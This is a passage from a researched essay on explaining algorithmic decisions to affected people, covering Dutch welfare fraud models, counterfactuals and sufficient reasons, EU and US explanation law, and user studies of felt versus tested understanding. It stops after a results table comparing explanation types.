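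The city would have struggled to give these people reasons even if it had wanted to. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective judgements. One recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". Another input coded native language as a number. Half the people in the data had a zero for it, and the city did not know what zero meant. The trees also sent men and women down different branches, so the same trait could raise one person's score and lower another's.

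Rotterdam gave the journalists a feature ranking in its first release of documents. But to find out how the features affected a person's score, the journalists needed the trained model, which they received only later. They then started with a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked 16,815th on a list where anyone past 27,000th was at risk of investigation. Changing his sex moved him up 4,542 places, and giving him two children moved him up another 2,134. Two more changes, to his relationship history and his ability to pay his bills, put him past the threshold. A recipient could have used that information. But the Pulitzer Center also reports that outside auditors found in 2021 that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

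El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* ("Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination"), judged that the city could not meaningfully explain the model to citizens. They were a committee of two ombudsman's office staff, two academics and a city alderman, and their advice was not binding. They wrote that, with boosted trees, a city could tell people only how many trees had selected them because of their age and how many because of their living situation. A simpler profile would let the city tell people that it selected them because they were between certain ages and lived in a certain type of household.

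The committee overlooked attributions, which Rotterdam could have calculated with TreeSHAP. The sentence about the trees isn't quite right either, since boosted trees add to a score and don't select anyone. But the simpler profile still has an advantage over attributions because it gives the whole condition. A recipient who lives alone and gets a letter about housemates knows at once that the city has made a mistake.

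Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, screened new applications for welfare. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. With this kind of model, the city could have shown applicants how much each input added to their score and invited them to correct any errors, since 15 facts are a manageable number to check. If 1 percent of entries were wrong, as in Rudin's calculation, 14 percent of Amsterdam's files would contain a mistake, compared with 96 percent of Rotterdam's.

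*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, says the model makes it clear which data led to a flag. But the entry describes a tool for caseworkers, who are trained to use its output, and doesn't mention giving applicants their own results.

The city stopped the project for other reasons. In an early test, Smart Check was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers removed most of this difference by changing the weights of cases in the training data. They then ran a pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that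 needed one. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot.

Reading the model would not have revealed this bias. Sex and nationality were not among the 15 inputs, and a curve for the number of addresses doesn't show which groups tend to have many addresses. The city found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, which it could also have done with a forest. The pilot also doesn't show that readable models are less accurate, because no ensemble was run on the same applications for comparison, and Rotterdam's 500-tree model had also performed badly. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally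 flagged only about 7 percent of people.

Some of the people concerned had never wanted a readable model. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, asked the city to drop the experiment. The council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate, an objection that showing people the model's curves could not have addressed.

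### Readable models can still be misread

The main objection to the third view is that people may misunderstand a model even when they can see all of it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 online workers in the United Kingdom, about four in five of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each worker saw explanations of a model that predicted whether a person was at high risk of a disease. The model was a decision tree for half of the workers and a logistic regression for the other half. Rudin would consider both models readable.

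Each participant saw four explanations, for four supposedly different diseases:

- the model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of its weights
- a bar chart of global feature importance
- a map of how the prediction for one person would change if two features changed
- a counterfactual explanation, which gave a change that would have led to a different result

Participants read two statements with each explanation and had to mark each one as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave the answer for only one of them, although the other also sounded relevant. For the bar chart, one statement that couldn't be inferred was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk. Ana and Ben had the same problem, because the bars don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk.

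| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

Participants who could see the complete model answered a question about it correctly only half the time, whereas guessing would have been right a third of the time. They were even worse at noticing what an explanation left out, managing 39 percent at best, with counterfactual explanations, and significantly less with the other three. The bar chart was one of the explanations people found easiest and one of those that misled them most. Participants who read too much into the bar chart, or into the model itself, were more confident than those who realised they couldn't know.

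Decision trees misled people more often than logistic regressions did, though people understood what the explanations showed about equally well for both. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people read more into a model when it looks simple. For example, participants tended to assume that the feature at the top of a tree was the most important, which is not always true.

Participants in the study answered only one question of each kind per explanation, and the questions differed, so part of the gap between explanations may come from the wording. Nobody had their own health or money at stake, and a person facing an accusation might read more or less carefully. The tree and the equation were also harder to follow than a three-line scorecard. But people could still misread a scorecard. Ana's teacher might think two points for even sentences means they are twice as suspicious as clean spelling,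 or that a total of three means Ana probably cheated. The scorecard supports neither conclusion, because it doesn't show how often the students it flags have done anything wrong.

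## Fourth view: answer the question of the person affected

A teacher who misreads a scorecard lacks the answer she needs, even though she can see the whole model. Supporters of the fourth view therefore start with the question the flagged person is asking. They judge an explanation by whether that person can understand it, check it and use it to contest the decision. They accept any kind of model from which someone can get such an answer.

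### Why this rather than that?

Much of the case for this view comes from Miller's survey, which concluded that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative. Ana may want to know why the detector flagged her essay instead of clearing it, or why it flagged hers and not her friend Cara's. If the essays differ only in that Cara's sentences are uneven, the answer to the second question is that Ana's sentences are even, and there is no need to mention vocabulary or spelling.

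Miller also concluded that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and usually pick out one or two, often the unusual ones. They care more about causes than about probabilities, so Ana would learn little from hearing that most essays like hers come from machines. Broniatowski's psychological argument leads to similar advice. If people decide mainly on the gist of what they read, a student who receives 22 signed numbers may take away only that the computer flagged her for cheating.

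Most of the research that Miller surveyed is about how people explain things to each other. This research is a good reason to try short, contrasting explanations, but it doesn't prove that flagged people will understand them.

### What would have cleared Ana

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in a case for the decision to change. For the small detector, anyone can find these by changing one feature at a time and looking up the new score:

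| Feature changed | Ana's attribution | Ana's new score | Ben's attribution | Ben's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | +0.292 | 0, **clear** | +0.208 | 1/3, **clear** |
| Vocabulary | +0.125 | 1/3, **clear** | −0.125 | 1, flag |
| Spelling | −0.167 | 1, flag | +0.167 | 1/3, **clear** |

Vocabulary has Ana's smallest attribution, yet changing it alone would have cleared her. Spelling has a larger one, but correcting her mistakes would only have raised her score. Ana therefore can't tell from the size of an attribution what would have changed the outcome. Shapley values for the flag itself rank vocabulary above spelling, but they still rank sentences above vocabulary (+0.417 against +0.292), although changing either sentences or vocabulary would have been enough to clear her.

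A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no fact can be dropped. A program can find one by elimination. For Ana it would go like this:

1. Start with all three facts: even sentences, common vocabulary and spelling mistakes.
2. Let the spelling vary. The detector flags the essay either way, so drop spelling.
3. Let the vocabulary vary. With unusual vocabulary, even sentences and spelling mistakes, the detector clears the essay, so keep vocabulary.
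4. Let the sentences vary. With uneven sentences, the detector clears the essay, so keep sentences too.

Ana's sufficient reason is sentences of similar length with common vocabulary, and Ben's is sentences of similar length with clean spelling. The university could now write Ana a useful note, with figures she could check herself. For example, using invented numbers, it could tell her that her sentences differed in length by three words on average and that 92 percent of her words were among the 2,000 most common, which together were enough for a flag whatever her spelling. It could add that a difference of five words, or a share below 90 percent, would have cleared her.

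The note would be exactly right about Ana's essay, even though the university kept its forest. Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply to a sufficient reason, just as it doesn't apply to an attribution. A sufficient reason leaves out most of the detector, but nothing it leaves out could have cleared Ana's essay while those two facts stayed the same.

### Exact reasons from a hundred trees

Sixty yes/no features allow more than a billion billion kinds of text, too many for a program to go through one by one. The program can instead write the trees as logical formulas and use a solver to check whether any case shares the chosen facts but gets a different majority vote. If no such case exists, the facts are sufficient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits Izza and Marques-Silva with making this practical for random forests in 2021,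 and Ignatiev and colleagues with doing so for boosted trees in 2022. The elimination method needs only about one check per feature, though Bassan and colleagues' results suggest that a single check can take very long in the worst case.

Researchers are still extending these methods. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) finds sufficient reasons for forests using a programming language designed for logic puzzles. Boosted trees add up their outputs instead of voting, so *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) checks whether the sum could cross the threshold while the chosen facts stay fixed. It also notes that such a reason guarantees only the decision, not the score. Ana's reason guarantees a flag, but her score could be 2/3 or 1.

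Solvers normally look for one reason at a time. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) gives a way to find all of them by turning a forest into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. Each tree feeds in "true" if it votes for a flag, and a sorting network, which puts its inputs in order, moves all the "trues" to the front. The output in the middle of the line is then true exactly when at least half of the trees voted for a flag. After further processing of the circuit, a program can read from it every sufficient reason for a decision and every shortest way to reverse it.

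They tested this on 19 public datasets, with forests of 9 to 100 trees, each at most four tests deep. Preparing a forest took up to 53 minutes per class. After that, listing every sufficient reason for a decision took less than a second on average for 15 of the datasets. On every dataset, a decision could be reversed by changing fewer than two features on average. This makes short counterfactuals possible, but decisions that are so easily reversed are a concern for anyone who relies on them.

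The forests were small, however, and nobody has shown that this method could list every reason for a model the size of Rotterdam's.

Ji and Darwiche also explain why it isn't enough to name the features. In their example, a decision tree predicts whether patients are susceptible to a disease. Susan is over 55 and overweight, with blood type A, and the tree predicts that she is susceptible. Her age and blood type are enough for this result, and it would have been the same with type B. Changing both her weight and her blood type would reverse the decision if she were normal weight with type O, but not if she were underweight with type AB. If a note said only that "weight and blood type" could have changed the result, Susan wouldn't know which changes would have done so. A useful note has to give the values.

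### Impossible changes and too many reasons

Counterfactuals can propose changes that nobody can make, such as being ten years younger. That is a serious fault in advice to someone who plans to apply again, but an impossible change may be the most useful one for someone contesting a decision. A welfare recipient who learned that the city would not have investigated a man in her position would have grounds for a complaint. Ana doesn't need advice either. She has already written her essay honestly and wants to know which measurements to dispute.

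Changing one feature can change others. If Ana shortened half of her sentences, she would also change the essay's reading ease, so a detector that measured both might not clear her as promised. Exact methods guard against every combination of values, including those that no real essay could have, so they may list more facts than necessary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that developers can build constraints between features into the calculation, but somebody first has to know what they are.

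A decision can also have far too many sufficient reasons. In the twin detector, where tree 3 votes "machine" if a text has spelling mistakes, Ana has two: common vocabulary with even sentences, and spelling mistakes with even sentences. If the university told her only the first, she might think rarer words would have cleared her, but the second would still apply. She would have to change her sentences, or both her vocabulary and her spelling. On one of Ji and Darwiche's datasets, which had 34 features, the decisions of a forest of only 16 trees had an average of 761 sufficient reasons each.

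A university could send the shortest reason, or the one the student can check most easily, and add the shortest counterfactual so that the student doesn't draw the wrong conclusion from that reason. Miller's findings support sending only one or two reasons, but whoever chooses them also decides which reasons the student won't hear about.

Counterfactuals could also help cheats, which worries supporters of a global ranking. If Ana and Ben compared notes, their two reasons would together cover every text that the small detector flags. Students would need many more notes to reconstruct a larger forest, but they do talk to each other. The university could withhold the notes until nobody can resubmit, but that would protect only this year's marking. A bank that suspects a payment might reasonably refuse to say anything. How much to disclose depends on how easily people can change what the detector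 measures and how much a false flag harms them.

### What the law requires

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The main ruling on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company. When she asked for the logic, the company gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. This was in effect a feature ranking in which all the listed features were equally important. Langenbucher and Bauer add in *Explaining Credit Scores* that her score was excellent, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

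An Austrian court decided in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, then concluded that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. She went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's answer included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

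The EU court ruled in February 2025 and summarised its ruling in a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, and according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested, but did not require, a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that objects because of trade secrets has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

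A bar chart of feature importance would probably fail this test on its own, because it doesn't show how the company used one person's data.

Langenbucher and Bauer, both professors in Frankfurt, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. The court denied CK access to the formula because it was too complicated, but although she might not understand it, an expert working for her could. They also worry that lenders can choose which counterfactuals to disclose. If a lender would have accepted an applicant who had one credit card fewer, or who lived in a different neighbourhood, it could mention only the credit card. That explanation would be true, but the applicant would have no way to discover the other one. They propose that a neutral body with access to the model should produce explanations in a standard form. This seems a sensible precaution, since a company with hundreds of reasons to choose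 from could pick the ones that make it look best.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A university could argue that the right doesn't apply to Ana because a teacher makes the final decision. But Langenbucher and Bauer explain that the court treats calculating a credit score as an automated decision in itself, even though another company acts on it. A university whose teachers routinely followed the detector might therefore lose that argument.

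Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. The person affected can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list, but to no others. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide on welfare benefits and systems that detect cheating in tests, though it is unclear whether essays written at home count as tests. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

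The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that lawmakers kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 when they amended it this summer. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so on its face it already applies. But the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems on the list to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Someone who invoked Article 86 before then could expect a dispute about whether any system yet counts as high-risk, so December 2027 is the safer date to plan for.

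For decades, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, a lender has to give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons in an adverse-action notice and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, which agrees with Miller. But the commentary also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant may therefore learn which feature mattered but not in which direction, as with the bar chart.

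The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's result on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or with the average among all applicants. The first comparison comes closer to explaining why the lender refused this person instead of accepting her. The second uses the same kind of starting point as Shapley values. With either method, changing the listed factors might still not have led to a loan.

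### Nine legal experts and a random forest

Few studies have shown people outside machine learning a forest's global feature ranking and asked whether it explains a decision. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) did so with nine legal experts, six of whom also gave interviews. The experts acted as in-house legal advisers to a bank whose random forest had refused loans to two customers, one correctly and one by mistake. The forest was trained on German credit records and was about 82 percent accurate.

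All nine saw a global chart of average Shapley values. Each also saw two of three local explanations: Shapley values for the customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one giving the reason for the refusal and the other a way to reverse it.

The global chart did worst. The experts thought it was unclear to an average customer and gave too little information for the customer to understand the refusal, check whether it was lawful or contest it. They also found that it lacked any reference to the customer's own case. One suspected that the chart was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would help.

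Most answers described the counterfactuals as unclear to an average customer, but a small majority considered them suitable for contesting a decision. One expert noted that customers could at least check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought the counterfactuals were "great to make a customer happy" but could not see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. Opinions on the Shapley values and the rules were also divided. Several experts wanted a plain written text with the charts, and some wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as describe how the model reached it.

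Whether the refusal was correct made no clear difference to the experts. That makes sense, because these explanations describe only what the model did, not whether the customer would have repaid the loan.

The study had nine participants, and only four of them saw the rules. The participants were lawyers guessing what ordinary customers would understand. The study also took place before the AI Act's right to an explanation was settled, and assessed the charts only against data protection law. Still, if specialists in explaining automated decisions struggled with the charts, a bank's customers would probably need help with them.

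### Putting it in plain words

Several researchers have tried to supply the written text that the experts missed. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, describe a program that sends Shapley values to ChatGPT with a description of each feature, the purpose of the model and the kind of reader. They tried it on boosted trees that predict liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. Five lay people and two doctors rated how understandable they found three versions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

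| Explanation | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Charts with general text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Charts with tailored text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The lay people clearly preferred the text, but even the tailored version scored only a little above the middle of the scale. The study measured only how well people felt they understood, without testing whether they did, and seven people are too few to support firm conclusions.

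Another approach is to choose features that people understand before training the model. In a pilot reported in *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to rate the features of two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one of medical measurements used to tell smokers from non-smokers. Everyday words didn't always make a feature easy to understand. People rated "hearing (left)" the hardest of the medical features, probably because they didn't know how it was measured. The pilot produced sample explanations but did not test them on anyone.

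The same researchers did so in September 2026, in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. For each dataset they took the eight or nine most informative features, kept the five that a new group of people had rated easiest to understand, and trained a random forest on those. It was about as accurate as a forest trained on the five most informative features. On the medical dataset, however, using only five features lowered balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on smokers and on non-smokers) from 83 percent with all 24 features to about 75.5 percent with either set of five.

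A template then turned each forest's Shapley values into a sentence or two. When 59 people rated these texts one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the texts with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone company and 0.08 points higher for the medical data. Neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the texts in pairs and chose the one they understood better. They picked the version with understandable features in 185 of 300 choices for the phone company and 200 of 300 for the medical data. People seem to notice the difference when they see both versions side by side, but a flagged person would see only one. As in the liver study, nobody tested what the participants had understood, for example by asking them to predict the model's output for another customer.

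Well-written text can also be wrong about the model. Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient, so they added instructions to prevent this. Their published example also says that one patient's high level of a liver enzyme may be "due to alcohol use", although the model had no information about drinking. A patient who doesn't drink could reasonably think this claim came from the model. NotAI.AI's rules forbid such additions, but in published tests only other language models have checked its texts.

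Templates are safer because they can't invent a cause, but they repeat any mistake in the numbers. One sample explanation in the pilot by Rossberg and colleagues predicts that a customer will stay with the phone company partly because of a tenure of 6,487.79. The dataset counts tenure in months, so that is more than 540 years. A customer would spot that mistake immediately, because people know roughly how long they have had a phone contract, but Ana couldn't spot a wrong figure for how predictable her sentences are to a language model.

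## Do lay people understand what they are shown?

All four views depend on people understanding what they are shown. Supporters of a global ranking expect readers to learn what a detector relies on, and supporters of attributions expect Ana to learn what counted against her. Researchers can test these expectations, but the results depend a great deal on whether they ask people if they understand or check whether they do.

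Felt understanding is what people report, usually by rating their agreement with a statement such as "I understand how the model works". Tested understanding is how well they answer questions about the model with right answers, often by forward simulation. A university might care about both, since a student who feels baffled may give up on an appeal, and one who wrongly feels sure may base it on the wrong feature. If Ana concludes from the bar chart that her spelling got her flagged, she will spend her appeal arguing about the one feature that counted in her favor.

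It is much easier to measure whether people feel they understand an explanation than whether they do, and many projects measure only the feeling. Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch (2025) built an interactive tool with four kinds of local explanation and interviewed experts and lay users, who found it helpful. Other projects don't involve users at all. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) cites one review in which fewer than 21 percent of papers on counterfactual explanations had tested them on real users, and another in which fewer than 5 percent of papers included such tests.

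### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a bicycle works until they try to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants rated their understanding of various devices and natural phenomena, tried to explain them, and then rated their understanding lower. The illusion is weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films. It affects almost everyone, unlike the better-known tendency of unskilled people to overrate their skill.

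Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes:

- People confuse what they can see in front of them with what they will be able to remember.
- They can name a thing's parts and take this for knowing how the parts work together.
- They can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, whereas anyone can tell whether they know the capital of France.
- They rarely practise explaining complicated things, so they rarely find out that they can't.

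The second cause may be a problem for feature rankings, because a ranking lists a model's parts with a number beside each. Nobody seems to have tested rankings for this illusion, but researchers have tested Shapley values for it on a random forest.

### A hundred trees and seven facts about a borrower

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues asked people to imagine lending money through a website. A forest of 100 trees used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependents, to predict the risk of a missed payment. It was right about 83 percent of the time.

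Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked features that raised the predicted risk, blue cells marked features that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger Shapley values. Hovering over a cell showed its value. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32 percent. Participants could also load 16 new requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

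Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part on a video call with a moderator. Another 107, all required to have a degree, took part alone through a crowdsourcing site. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI, so they were lay users, though well educated.

They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 several times. A 1 meant that they could name the features and what the model predicted. A 4 meant that they understood how important the features were relative to each other, which is about as much as a perfect reader could get from a global ranking. A 7 meant that they knew how much each value mattered and how the features interacted. These are the average ratings:

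| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The Shapley values made the crowd workers feel that they understood more. But by the end, 72 percent of them rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations, as did 63 percent of the moderated group. The crowd workers' final ratings were also well below those they gave before seeing any explanation.

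Nearly half of the moderated participants lost confidence after writing an explanation, but only a quarter of the crowd workers did. Most of the crowd workers stayed confident until they saw their results. They had also spent less than four minutes exploring the table, compared with almost ten in the moderated group.

In six of the eight test questions, participants read about a new borrower and chose which of five ranges the predicted risk fell into. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After studying a forest with only seven features, people did about one question better than chance. We can't confidently credit the Shapley values with even that gain, because everyone who took the test had seen them, and common sense about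 borrowers may have helped.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. They began with the colours, looking for columns with consistent patterns and cells that stood out. One soon decided that credit history alone determined the prediction, then called up more requests and found an exception. Participants reasoned mostly about exceptions like this, either by copying an odd case into the simulator and changing one fact at a time or by comparing two similar borrowers.

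All six participants realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They remembered their findings as small stories, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and overlooked that gender had also played a part. Some assumed that effects always run in one direction, so if two dependents lower the risk, one must lower it by less. When a case contradicted this assumption, they called the AI illogical.

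These are sensible ways to investigate a model, but they failed because the combined attributions from 16 cases don't show the rules of a forest. Similarly, Ana's +0.125 for common vocabulary doesn't show that vocabulary counts only if the sentences are even.

Attributions explain single cases, but Chromik and colleagues tested whether people could predict new ones, so a supporter of attributions could fairly object that the test measured the wrong thing. The researchers thought that participants understood the explanations of individual borrowers and struggled only to generalise from them, but none of the eight questions checked this. Some of the final drop may also be an ordinary reaction to a low mark. Still, participants had felt that they understood the model even though they mostly did not.

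### The longest explanation felt clearest

Showing people the whole model might help if they generalise badly from single cases. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of the whole model. It used small single trees to predict heart disease, and such trees are much easier to explain than a forest.

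Forty-nine people, four-fifths of them aged 30 or under, read about imaginary patients whom a decision tree had classed as high or low risk. The local explanation gave the conditions on the patient's path through the tree. The global explanation listed every rule that led to high risk and showed which one the patient met. Participants also saw a short list of the features with positive Shapley values. After each explanation, they marked the features they thought mattered to the model, and the researchers calculated the share they got wrong. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

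| Explanation | Felt understanding | Too wordy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley list | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Local, smaller tree | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Local, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Global, smaller tree | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Global, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Participants felt they understood the global explanation of the larger tree best, but they made by far the most errors with it. The differences in felt understanding were not statistically significant, but the differences in error between local and global explanations were. Participants also found the global explanations wordy, though most still preferred them. Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped the 49 participants by their answers, and 38 were in groups that rated the global explanations most understandable.

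The error scores probably exaggerate the problem. After a local explanation, the correct answer was the features on the patient's path. After a global one, it was every feature in the tree, even though the explanation also named the single rule that applied, so someone who sensibly marked only the features in that rule would have lost points. Better wording might also prevent some mistakes. Many came from mixing up several measures of cholesterol, and others came from phrases such as "even if not a heavy smoker", which led about half or more of the participants to leave out the feature concerned.

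These global explanations were also far more informative than a bar chart, because they gave rules and the reader could find which ones applied to the patient. If people struggle with that, a feature ranking is unlikely to work better for questions about one patient, although it would be shorter.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added explanations to DashAI, a program for training models without programming, and tested it with ten machine-learning novices and ten experts. The model used data on similar past customers to predict which customers would leave a company. After a short training video, participants produced and interpreted a permutation-importance chart, which ranks the features, as well as partial dependence curves and Shapley values for one customer. The success rates were 100, 90 and 80 percent, respectively.

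This is only weak support for rankings because the standard for success was low. Participants succeeded if they displayed the explanation and interpreted it aloud, and the published criterion doesn't require the interpretation to be correct. The task therefore mainly tested whether people could use the program. Novices tended to rate the explanations more favourably than experts did, though with 20 people the difference could be chance. Experts complained more about missing detail.

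The typical participant agreed as strongly as possible that the explanations "show me how accurate [the model] is", even though none of the three is meant to show that. A permutation chart shows only falls in performance, not how good the performance was to begin with. Perhaps people read the statement loosely, or a tidy chart makes a model look accurate.

### One refused loan, four explanations

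*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) used a sample closer to the general public, 400 French adults chosen to match the population in age and gender. They imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months, and were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group got no explanation. Another got the kind of scorecard Rudin recommends, with points for each of six facts. The other two groups were told that a small neural network had refused the same loan. One of these got Shapley values, and the other got two counterfactuals, one for the size of the loan and one for its length.

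Everyone rated three kinds of understanding from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each kind.

| | No explanation | Scorecard | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the algorithm" (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Did this fact help or hurt me? (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| "I know how to change my application" (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
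| Which change would help? (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| "I can predict another application" (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| What if another fact were different? (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values were the best at saying whether a fact had counted for or against them, which is what Shapley values measure. They also felt more able to change the outcome than people who saw no explanation, but they were hardly any better at picking the change that would help.

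The test questions help to explain why. According to the model, the applicant would have had a better chance with a larger loan, of €3,500. Hardly anyone would guess that, which is presumably why people without an explanation did so badly. Shapley values don't show whether a larger or smaller loan would be better, a gap that Bilodeau and colleagues described mathematically. People seem to have relied on common sense instead, which led them to the wrong answer.

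Counterfactuals helped people predict the effects of the changes they mentioned. But people who saw them were worse than people with no explanation at predicting the effects of other changes, and felt more able to do it. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything else, and warns that companies could use them to distract people. This is plausible, and it fits Langenbucher and Bauer's worry about lenders who choose which counterfactual to disclose.

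The evidence for this result is weaker than for the others. The difference was only 0.22 of a question, and with 18 comparisons in the study, one like it could fairly easily occur by chance. The score also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so some of these people may have been more willing to admit what they couldn't tell, although their higher confidence is evidence against that explanation.

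The scorecard did best on four of the six measures and did better than no explanation on all six. Some of its advantage came from covering all six facts, since the questions went beyond the two that the counterfactuals mentioned. This completeness is also Rudin's argument for such models. However, the scorecard group still got about a third of the test questions wrong, which agrees with Xuan and colleagues' finding that people misread models they can see in full.

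### Shapley charts and their rivals

Better charts might be enough to make Shapley values clear to lay people. In the doctoral dissertation *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Meza Martínez (2023) redesigned four kinds of local explanation for people applying for bank loans: Shapley values, LIME, counterfactuals, and rules that are almost sufficient to determine the decision. Data scientists and interface researchers worked on the designs, and people tried them out after each round.

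Some of the problems were basic. In one version, blue bars favoured approval and red bars favoured refusal, but the bars that supported the decision always pointed the same way, so blue bars switched direction between approved and refused applicants. Readers complained that they had to keep mentally flipping the chart. With LIME, some people couldn't tell whether the numbers were percentages.

In the two main online tests, each participant studied one kind of explanation and then predicted the model's decisions on eight new applications.

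| | Rules | Counterfactuals | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 people: felt understanding (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.20 | 4.99 | 5.17 |
| 235 people: predictions right (0–8) | 4.31 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.52 |
| 252 people: felt understanding (1–7) | 4.08 | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.89 |
| 252 people: predictions right (0–8) | 5.73 | 5.39 | 5.90 | 5.54 |

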